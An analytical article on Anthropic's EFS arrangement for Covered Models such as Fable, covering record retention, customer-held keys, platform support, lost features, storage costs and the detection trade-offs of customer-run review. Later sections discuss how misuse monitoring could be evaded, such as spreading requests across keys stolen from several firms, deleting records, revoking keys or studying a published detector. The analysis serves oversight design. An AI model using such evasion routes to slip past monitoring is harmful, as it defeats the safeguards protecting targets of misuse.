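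Customer-managed keys work much as they did in June, when Anthropic offered them to eligible organizations for records on its own servers. Revoking the key would also stop the monitoring, because the monitoring software has to decrypt the records.

The third control lets a customer remove Anthropic's employees from the review. By default, approved reviewers at Anthropic can open a conversation after software flags it. If the customer turns off the "Anthropic Human Review" setting, Anthropic's share of the checking is done only by software, and the customer's own staff investigate the results.

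Customers can apparently turn off human review without moving their records. Anthropic's documentation lists certain restrictions that apply under EFS ZDR "or with Anthropic Human Review off", which suggests the two don't always go together. A law firm might choose this if it mainly worried about outsiders reading privileged documents and didn't want to run its own storage. But Anthropic would hold the firm's documents for 30 days, so a thief or a court could still look for them there.

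A small software company with no security staff might reasonably leave human review on, because an experienced reviewer at Anthropic may be better at recognizing an attack than whoever at the company receives the alert.

### Who runs the monitoring on each platform

Anthropic runs EFS on some platforms, while Amazon or Google runs it on others. The table shows the position in late November, as Pogorelec describes it:

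| Route to Claude | Who runs the monitoring | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Anthropic | Public beta |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Public beta |
| Google Cloud, version managed by Anthropic | Anthropic | Public beta |
| Google Cloud, version managed by Google | Google | Public beta |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Public beta |
| Microsoft Foundry | Not yet available | "Coming soon" |

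On Bedrock and the Google-managed version, all data stays within the cloud company's environment. If the insurer used Bedrock, Amazon's systems would search its records and create the Safety Case.

According to Anthropic, Bedrock records already stay in AWS under the 30-day default. EFS moves them into storage the customer controls. A bank that keeps its files with Amazon would have to trust Amazon to run the monitoring well, but it already trusts Amazon with the files.

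EFS is not yet available on Microsoft Foundry, so a Foundry customer that wants Fable must accept the 30-day default, qualify for the temporary exemption or use a different platform. In September, Anthropic named Microsoft's Azure Blob Storage as one of the places where customers could keep their records, but in November Pogorelec listed only Amazon S3 and Google Cloud Storage, depending on the deployment. Convective's summary of PSP, OpenAI's system, mentions storage with Amazon and Microsoft but not Google.

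EFS may also take longer to reach some of Anthropic's own products. In September, Anthropic said EFS would support Claude Code and Claude Enterprise, the plan that includes its chat apps, but Pogorelec's list for the beta contains only developer platforms. When a company runs Claude Code through the API, it follows the retention setting of its workspace, so programmers can probably use EFS that way. Anthropic refers ZDR customers who use Claude Code on the Enterprise plan to the Covered Models policies to find out whether they can use Fable.

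Anthropic is working on support for outside products whose customers qualify for EFS. If a bank uses Fable through another company's research tool, for example, someone has to decide whether the bank or the toolmaker stores the records and investigates the Safety Cases. The toolmaker can see which of its users sent a request, but the bank is more likely to know whether the request was legitimate. In the September announcement, the data company Snowflake described a version in which the records stay in its customer's environment, under the customer's keys.

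Only eligible organizations can join the public beta. They receive setup instructions, and EFS ZDR applies only once the setup takes effect. A company that sends confidential documents to Fable right after it is approved may therefore not have the protection yet.

### How long customers must keep the records

Published accounts differ on whether EFS requires 30 days of storage. In August, Sophia's source at Reuters said the 30-day requirement would remain. After the official announcement, The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reported that customers would store the data "under their own retention policies". That could mean customers can delete their records after a week, or only that they manage the storage themselves.

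The September announcement doesn't settle the question. Anthropic wrote there that customers can control the "storage and management" of their data, but also that effective detection requires keeping data "for a meaningful period of time". It didn't give the length of the rolling window.

Anthropic's later documentation points toward a 30-day retention period for EFS. Anthropic sets a minimum of 30 days by default for Covered Models, and describes EFS as a way to keep the "retained monitoring data" in the customer's cloud. This suggests that EFS changes where the records are stored without shortening the retention period. The developer documentation also applies the 30-day requirement "wherever Covered Models are offered". But both documents treat EFS as an alternative to the standard policies, so a general rule about Covered Models may not apply to it in every detail.

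Most likely, customers must keep the records for at least 30 days and can keep them longer. Both reports would then be partly right. A minimum also makes sense technically, because the monitoring software can't search records that the customer has deleted. OpenAI's PSP has the same minimum. But this is an inference, and a company should confirm the period in its setup instructions before writing it into a contract.

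Whether EFS has a 30-day minimum matters most to companies that delete data quickly. Suppose a law firm has promised a client that it will destroy working copies of documents within seven days. Under Legacy ZDR, it could send the documents to an older Claude model without creating a copy that it would later have to delete. If EFS has a 30-day minimum, the firm would break its promise by using Fable, even though the copy never left its own cloud account. By contrast, a bank that has to keep business records for years might want to keep the conversations anyway.

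### Features that stop working

Anthropic says none of the three controls changes the model's behavior, API prices or rate limits. That may be true of ordinary requests, but some customers will lose features they rely on. The limits below come from Anthropic's developer documentation and apply to its direct API, so they may differ on other platforms.

#### Batch jobs

Customers that use EFS ZDR or have turned off Anthropic Human Review can't submit new jobs to the batch service. The insurer might use this service to summarize a year of claim letters overnight. Anthropic's *Message Batches API* puts the saving at 50% over ordinary requests. A company that spends $50,000 a month on batch jobs would pay about $100,000 to do the same work with ordinary requests.

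EFS is stricter than Legacy ZDR about the batch service. Legacy ZDR doesn't cover the service either, but Anthropic lets those customers use it if they accept that it stores their data. EFS customers don't have that option, though they could presumably run batch jobs on less sensitive material in a separate workspace with standard retention.

#### Managed agents

Claude Managed Agents is a service in which Anthropic runs AI agents for customers and saves a transcript of each session. It doesn't run sessions under EFS ZDR or with human review off. A customer that wants an agent under EFS has to run the agent in its own software and send each step to Claude as an ordinary request. In the self-hosted version of the service, customers store the transcripts themselves, but the documentation lists that version as eligible only under Legacy ZDR.

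This may be a serious loss for some businesses. Long tasks that an agent performs by itself are one of the main uses for models like Fable, and building reliable software to run such agents takes time.

#### Structured outputs

Customers that use their own encryption key under EFS can't use structured outputs with Covered Models. This feature forces Claude to answer in an exact format that the customer defines. For example, the insurer might require every summary to contain a claim number, a date and an amount so that its database can read the answer.

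The reason may be that Anthropic caches the format definition separately from the conversation, and the customer's key might not protect the cached copy. The restriction also affects agents, which work more reliably because the same mechanism ensures that Claude uses the right format when it calls another program. Without it, developers can still ask for a format in the prompt, but their software has to check each answer and retry when Claude gets the format wrong.

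The insurer therefore has to choose between holding its own key and having guaranteed formats. If it already keeps the records in its own storage, it might decide that the extra protection from the key isn't worth the engineering work.

#### Features that work but fall outside EFS

Other features are riskier because the API doesn't block them. As under Legacy ZDR, it may let a customer upload files or have Claude run code on Anthropic's servers, but Anthropic stores that data under each feature's normal terms.

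Newer versions of Claude's web search and web page tools also fall outside EFS by default, because they run code to filter what they find. A developer has to turn off the filtering to bring them back under EFS. A company could easily miss this when it updates its software, because the search would work well either way.

Many common features remain eligible, including ordinary text requests, PDFs sent with a request, prompt caching and the tool that lets Claude operate a computer. A business that mainly uses Claude to summarize documents may notice little difference.

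### What EFS costs

Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but a customer that stores its own records pays the cloud provider for the storage, which is cheap, as well as for reading and writing the records and moving data out of the cloud.

If a company sends a million requests a day, and each request and its answer come to 20 kilobytes, or about 3,000 words, it adds 20 gigabytes of records a day. Keeping them for 30 days means holding 600 gigabytes at any time. At 1 megabyte per request and answer, the company holds 30 terabytes. Amazon has long charged about 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month for standard S3 storage in its main US regions, so storage costs about $14 a month in the first case and $690 in the second.

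The larger size is realistic for agents. The program usually resends the whole conversation with each request, so requests get longer as the agent works. If each step adds 10 kilobytes, the conversation reaches 1 megabyte after 100 steps, but the 100 requests add up to about 50 megabytes. A well-designed system could avoid storing the repeated parts. If EFS stores each request in full, a company with many agents would probably have much larger records than one that summarizes letters.

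Other charges can easily exceed the cost of storage. The next table adds two of them, assuming half a cent for every thousand files written and 9 cents for each gigabyte that leaves the cloud. These are also close to Amazon's long-standing US prices, without volume discounts:

| Monthly cost | 20 KB per request | 1 MB per request |
|---|---|---|
| Storing 30 days of records | $14 | $690 |
| Writing one file per request | $150 | $150 |
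| Moving each record out of the cloud once | $54 | $2,700 |

The cost of writing depends on whether EFS creates a separate file for each request. If it put a thousand requests in each file, the $150 would fall to 15 cents.

The cost of moving data depends on where the monitoring software runs and how often it reads the records. Cloud companies often charge little or nothing when data stays within the same region, so a Bedrock customer may avoid most of this cost. But if software outside the cloud read the entire 30-day window every day, it would move each record 30 times, raising the cost from $2,700 to $81,000 before discounts. Anthropic has a good reason to avoid this design, but customers should ask how the software reads their records before they estimate the bill.

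Staff time is harder to price. Suppose the company receives one Safety Case each working day, and an analyst who costs $100 an hour needs two hours to investigate it. That would cost about $4,200 a month, more than any figure in the table. If most cases were false alarms, most of that money would go to confirming that nothing was wrong. A large bank could give the work to its existing security team, but a smaller company might have to hire someone. It would also need people to set up the storage, manage the keys and make sure the monitoring software never loses access.

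None of this is likely to decide whether most businesses use Fable. Twenty kilobytes of English text is about 5,000 tokens, the pieces of words that AI companies charge for. Even at one dollar per million tokens, a million such requests a day would cost $150,000 a month. Storage would cost less than 0.01% of that. Losing the batch discount could matter far more, because it raises the price of the requests themselves.

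## Is it zero retention, and does it detect as much?

In its September announcement, Anthropic described EFS as combining the privacy of ZDR with "state-of-the-art safeguards for detecting misuse". Critics have mostly disputed the privacy claim. The detection claim would be harder for outsiders to test without a published detection rate.

### The dispute over the label

MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI agents, calls EFS "closer to zero data custody, with Anthropic keeping a standing read permission". Legacy ZDR doesn't keep an unflagged prompt after Claude has answered, whereas EFS requires a copy to be kept, probably for 30 days, and the monitoring software can return to it throughout that time. FIS, a financial technology company that endorsed EFS, implicitly acknowledged that data is still retained when it welcomed "keeping retained data in our own account".

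The copy creates risks for the customer. Someone who breaks into the customer's cloud account might steal the conversations. If the customer expects a lawsuit, it may have to preserve relevant conversations for years and then hand them over. Employees lose some privacy too. If an employee asks Claude how to report a manager for harassment, the employer's administrators might be able to read the question under EFS. Under Legacy ZDR, the employer would have no copy unless it kept its own logs.

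Anthropic can answer that ZDR was always a promise about what the provider keeps. It never stopped customers from keeping their own copies, and Anthropic's software always had to read the prompts. Zero retention also wasn't the main concern for many of the large customers. Help Net Security concluded that they objected to the reviewer, and Wells Fargo's security chief said EFS gave the bank "exactly what we asked for". A bank already has to keep many business records, so another copy encrypted with its own keys adds little risk. Omar Santos, an engineer at Cisco quoted by Pogorelec, considers this control over data critical for security-sensitive organizations to adopt advanced AI.

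These endorsements are good evidence of what big buyers wanted, but Help Net Security points out that they come from a self-selected group, not a market survey. Some also claim too much. Cognition, which makes AI software engineers, said that under EFS "customer data and identities never leave our side", but the data has to reach the computers that run Claude for Claude to work on it.

MindStudio's description doesn't fit every platform either. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, Amazon or Google holds the read permission. Customers that hold their own key can also end the permission, according to Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys*, though they would presumably then have to stop using Fable under EFS.

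The table below shows who could obtain an ordinary prompt that the real-time filters didn't flag. It assumes an EFS customer stores its own records and has turned off human review by Anthropic.

| Who might get the prompt | Legacy ZDR | 30-day rule | EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief in the provider's storage | No | Yes | No |
| A reviewer at Anthropic | No | If later monitoring flags it | No |
| The customer's administrators, or a thief in its cloud | Only if the customer keeps logs | Only if the customer keeps logs | Yes |

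Whether "zero data retention" is a fair name therefore depends on what the customer has promised others. Under EFS, a company can still tell its clients that its AI supplier doesn't store their documents, apart from the exceptions for flagged text and legal requirements, but it can't promise that no copy of the conversation exists.

### Flagged text under EFS

Anthropic's right to keep flagged text for up to two years probably applies to EFS on Anthropic's own platforms. In its developer documentation, Anthropic lists EFS ZDR as one of three data handling arrangements and puts the two-year exception under the heading "Retention regardless of arrangement". But the text under that heading mentions "ZDR or HIPAA arrangements" without naming EFS, so this isn't certain.

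In Pogorelec's account, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer to the customer, which seems to conflict with this. Both could be true, because a real-time filter can flag an exchange before the transfer, and Anthropic might keep that exchange separately. The later monitoring would produce only a Safety Case and leave the text where it was.

If Anthropic does keep flagged exchanges, EFS is no worse than Legacy ZDR on this point, because Legacy ZDR has the same exception. But a law firm that chose EFS to keep Anthropic's employees away from privileged documents should ask who can open a flagged exchange and whether the firm's own key protects it. For Bedrock and the Google-managed version, the firm would have to ask Amazon or Google, because Anthropic's retention documentation doesn't apply to those services.

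### Proving that only software reads the records

Anthropic promises that none of its employees can read an EFS customer's conversations. It could let outsiders assess that promise by publishing a detailed design of the system, showing which programs can decrypt the records and what stops an employee from using the same access. Security experts could then look for flaws, though a design shows only how a system is supposed to work. Anthropic published a white paper of this kind for the 30-day rule, but it covered records that Anthropic held itself.

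Outside auditors could test the real system by listing everyone able to use the monitoring software's credentials, trying to open a record from an ordinary employee's account, and checking several months of access logs for anything unexplained. Customers would still have to trust the auditors, and an audit can't rule out changes made after it ends.

Hardware attestation could provide continuous evidence. It would work roughly like this:

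1. The monitoring program runs in a protected part of a processor.
2. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the program, which changes if anyone alters the code, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. The customer's key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a version an auditor has approved.
4. If they match, the key service lets the program decrypt the records.

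If an employee replaced the monitoring program with one that displayed conversations on a screen, the fingerprint would no longer match and the records would stay encrypted. Amazon and Google already sell cloud services that work this way, and Apple uses attestation to protect the requests that iPhones send to its AI servers.

Attestation proves which program is running, but someone still has to establish that the program is harmless. A badly designed one could copy a client's name into an alert. Anthropic would also need a new approval each time it improved the software. Apple publishes its server software for inspection, but attackers could study a published misuse detector to learn what it misses, so a trusted auditor would probably have to inspect Anthropic's in private.

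Neither Anthropic's September announcement nor Pogorelec's report on the beta mentions hardware attestation or an audit of the monitoring software. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) includes a February list of possible security projects. One was a study of confidential computing, which relies on hardware attestation, for Anthropic's own model development, but by April the company had chosen two other projects. One of those produced a prototype that checks whether an output came from a particular version of a model. The prototype could reveal that someone had tampered with Claude, but it wouldn't show who had read a customer's records.

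In the meantime, customers can learn something from their own logs, where a cloud provider can record each time an outside account opens a file or uses a decryption key. The log wouldn't show whether a person or a program was using the account, but the pattern of access might suggest which. Monitoring software would probably read large batches of records on a schedule, while a curious employee might open three conversations about one merger.

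### When a customer ignores an alert or deletes the records

Detection under EFS depends on the customer in a way it doesn't under the 30-day rule. The customer's security team is supposed to report back to Anthropic on each Safety Case, but neither the September announcement nor the general retention documentation sets a deadline for reporting or a penalty for ignoring a case. Customers should check their contracts and setup instructions for both.

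If a customer doesn't respond, Anthropic still has its real-time filters running and could suspend the account. But suspending a hospital's account over an alert that no one at Anthropic can investigate would be drastic. If the alert was false, the hospital would lose its AI tools because its security team was slow to answer a message.

The same two documents don't explain what happens when a customer deletes its records early. Anthropic could easily notice, at least on its own platforms, because it charges for every request. If it billed a customer for a million requests and the monitoring software found only 990,000 records, 10,000 would be missing. Cloud storage can also lock files so that nobody can delete them before a set date. This would help if a thief got into both the customer's Claude account and its cloud account and tried to erase the evidence.

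A revoked key is harder to handle because an administrator tidying up old permissions could easily cut off the monitoring by accident. Anthropic could then refuse further requests to Fable, as its API already does when an organization hasn't turned on the required storage. That would prevent unmonitored use, but one wrong setting could also shut down a bank's customer service. A grace period of a few hours would avoid most accidental shutdowns, but it would also give an attacker who could revoke the key a few hours of unmonitored use.

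### Can a company investigate its own staff?

A company is well placed to investigate a stolen key or a false alarm about an honest employee, but misuse by a dishonest employee is harder to investigate. Suppose a salesperson uses Fable to get into a competitor's customer database. The employer will probably want to stop this, but may prefer to do so quietly and tell Anthropic the alert was a mistake. If a manager ordered the break-in, the people investigating the Safety Case may work for that manager. Even in an honest company, the culprit could be the person who receives the alert, because security staff have the skills to misuse Fable and a plausible excuse for suspicious requests. A company with only one security specialist can't send the alert to a separate team, as a large bank could.

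Anthropic has accepted customer-side review for some of its riskiest users. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lets approved security professionals use its models with weaker cybersecurity filters. Participants must normally accept data retention, even for Opus and Sonnet models that don't otherwise require it, and humans review automated flags by default. But an organization that already has a retention exemption can use every model in the program without data retention, as long as the work is internal. This includes Mythos 5.2, although the temporary exemption by itself covers only Fable.

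So an exempt company could use Anthropic's most capable model for otherwise restricted security work without anyone having to keep the text. But companies that offer their own customers a security product through the program have to keep retention on. Anthropic evidently trusts companies to supervise their own employees more than to supervise outsiders who use their products.

Anthropic compensates partly by checking members before they start. For Red Team Access, the level for people who carry out authorized attacks on computer systems, an organization must confirm that it does background checks, and it can approve at most 75 users. Members must also replace their API keys at least every seven days, which reduces the damage from stolen keys without storing any prompts. Under this rule, the group that used one stolen key for about three weeks would have had to steal a new one each week. From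 15 December, even the program's lowest level will ban long-lived keys. EFS customers could do the same without waiting for Anthropic to require it.

### Attacks that involve several customers

Anthropic justified the 30-day rule partly by the need to connect misuse "across time and accounts". EFS clearly covers time, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify whether "accounts" includes the accounts of different customers, whose records are now in separate clouds.

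In the earlier worked example, which used invented numbers, twenty independent suspicious requests from one account raised the probability of an attacker to about 51%. If a thief spreads those requests evenly over keys stolen from five companies, each company's records contain only four. The odds of an attacker are then 16 in a million for each account, too low for any sensible system to raise an alert.

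Anthropic might link these accounts without comparing anyone's conversations. If requests using all five keys suddenly came from the same network address, Anthropic could add up the risk scores and get back to 51%. If it keeps its classifier results under EFS, as it does under Legacy ZDR, it already has some of the scores it would need. But a careful thief would use a different address for each key.

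To find such a thief, the software would have to detect that the requests themselves were related, for example because they all concerned the same target. It could search each customer's records for the target's name and report only whether it found a match. But customers might object even to that, since a bank that insisted on holding its own keys may not want a program to compare its conversations with a rival's.

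Attacks across platforms are even harder to connect, because Anthropic's software can't search the records on Bedrock or the Google-managed version. A thief with a Bedrock key and a key for Anthropic's API would leave evidence in two separate systems. The companies could warn each other about suspicious network addresses or stolen keys, as security teams often do, but Pogorelec doesn't mention any such exchange in EFS.

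Under the 30-day default, Anthropic can search all the records on its own platforms for a newly discovered method of attack. Under EFS on those platforms, it could presumably update the monitoring software to search each customer's records for that method. Anthropic would detect almost as much if the software could recognize the method by itself, but less if a person had to read several companies' conversations together to understand what was happening.

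### What Anthropic learns from a Safety Case

Under OpenAI's PSP, OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert. For EFS, Anthropic's announcement and Pogorelec's report describe only what the customer receives. On Anthropic's own platforms, its software writes the Safety Case, so the company can probably tell that a case exists and what kind of misuse it concerns. On Bedrock, Amazon's systems write the case, and Anthropic may learn nothing unless Amazon or the customer shares it.

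Without the text, Anthropic will find it harder to improve its safeguards. In February, it worried that giving every customer ZDR would hamper its ability to "continually learn from real-world usage". Anthropic has promised not to train classifiers on EFS records, so if a bank discovers a new kind of attack, Anthropic can't use it to improve the filters that protect a hospital unless the bank chooses to share what it found.

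Anthropic's public reports could become less detailed for the same reason. According to Pogorelec's summary, Anthropic's account of the operation against roughly fifty organizations describes an AI agent that delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords and other credentials from one session to the next. Other companies can use such details to recognize similar attacks, but Anthropic couldn't have learned them from an alert that contains no prompts or responses.

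False alarms are a less obvious problem. Anthropic acknowledges that human reviewers help by clearing mistaken flags. If customers close false Safety Cases without telling Anthropic, it won't know that its software is flagging too much, and busy analysts may start to ignore the alerts. Customers could fix much of this by returning a one-word verdict on each case, such as "theft" or "mistake", which would reveal almost nothing confidential.

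EFS probably detects less than the 30-day default when an attack involves several customers or when the customer itself is the culprit. Within one honest company it might detect about as much, and the company's own staff may judge the alerts better than Anthropic could. It should detect more than the temporary exemption, which leaves hardly any records to search.

### Retention in Anthropic's safety reasoning

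Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. In 2025, Anthropic applied the policy's stricter ASL-3 standard to Claude Opus 4, which required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". Opus 4 isn't a Covered Model, so approved customers could use it under ZDR. Anthropic apparently believed it could meet the standard for that model without storing every customer's text.

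By February 2026 Anthropic was less sure that this would last. One of its roadmap goals was to work out how ZDR could remain safe "even as AI capabilities improve". In May it decided not to set a new public goal with a deadline, because it expected its internal processes to keep the work moving. So it didn't miss a target on its public roadmap when it relaxed the 30-day rule in September.

Anthropic changed its practice without withdrawing its argument for retention. The August risk report relied on retention, and Anthropic repeated the argument in September when it offered the temporary exemption. Its Cyber Verification Program requirements, which it revised in October, still give monitoring of cyber misuse as the reason for retention and still let exempt organizations avoid it.

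It could defend both if exempt customers add very little risk. As an invented example, suppose they send 5% of Fable's traffic and misuse it a tenth as often as everyone else. They would then account for only about half a percent of all misuse, and going without stored records of it might be acceptable for a few months. The argument weakens if attackers start looking for exempt companies' keys because activity on those keys isn't stored.

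To test this defense, someone would need to know how much traffic is exempt and how often thieves have used exempt customers' keys. Anthropic might not have to publish those figures. Since 29 April, its Responsible Scaling Policy has allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the company's directors, to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. A reviewer with access to the figures could check whether the case for releasing Fable still holds for customers whose records nobody keeps.
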